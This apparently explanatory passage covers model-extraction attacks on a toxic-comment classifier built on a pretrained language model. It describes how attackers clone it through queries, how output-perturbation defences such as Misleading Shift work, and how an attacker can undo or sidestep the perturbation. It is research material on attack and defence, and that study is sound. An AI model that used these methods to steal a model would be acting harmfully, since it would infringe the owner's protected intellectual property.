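The framework's main practical test used a classifier that labels comments as normal or toxic, trained on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The attacker sent 1,000 to 5,000 sentences, either from the same dataset or from another hate-speech collection, and trained a small network on top of a pretrained language model. With no defence, 1,000 queries were enough to train a clone with 85% accuracy.

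Reverse sigmoid and random shuffling of the probabilities hardly hindered the clone. Adaptive misinformation helped a little, but less when the attacker used many sentences or drew them from the training distribution. Wang and colleagues' own defence, Misleading Shift, hindered the clone much more. It finds the class that most often gets the highest probability across the queries, adds a constant δ to that class's log-probability in every answer, and rescales the probabilities.

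Suppose most of the queries are normal comments, and the classifier gives a toxic one probabilities of 0.2 for normal and 0.8 for toxic before perturbation. The service returns about (0.40, 0.60) with δ = 1 and (0.83, 0.17) with δ = 3, so at the higher setting the customer gets the wrong label. The clones learned to label nearly every comment normal, and their F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of flagged comments that are toxic, fell almost to zero.

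This is strong protection against an attacker who trains on the returned answers without altering them. An attacker who knows δ can subtract it from the log-probability and recover the clean answer exactly. Without knowing δ, an attacker could still use a few labelled comments to choose a lower threshold for calling a comment toxic. The F1 score depends only on the clone's final labels, so a clone could score near zero and still rank toxic comments above normal ones.

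### Evidence from commercial services

The experiments on reverse sigmoid, MAD, adaptive misinformation, GRAD², ModelGuard and ADS-C use public datasets and don't show whether any company deliberately perturbs its classifier's probabilities. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox makes reverse sigmoid easy to add to a service, but its availability is not evidence that any provider uses it.

It is also hard for customers to tell whether a service perturbs its probabilities. They see only the returned values, and unusually flat ones could come from a deliberate defence, ordinary recalibration or an uncertain model. Oliynyk and colleagues note that commercial services hide their models and may change them without notice, which can make it impossible to measure a clone's accuracy on the original task. They still recommend testing attacks on real services, but warn that a successful theft, even for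 research, may destroy the owner's intellectual property because the law protects models as trade secrets.
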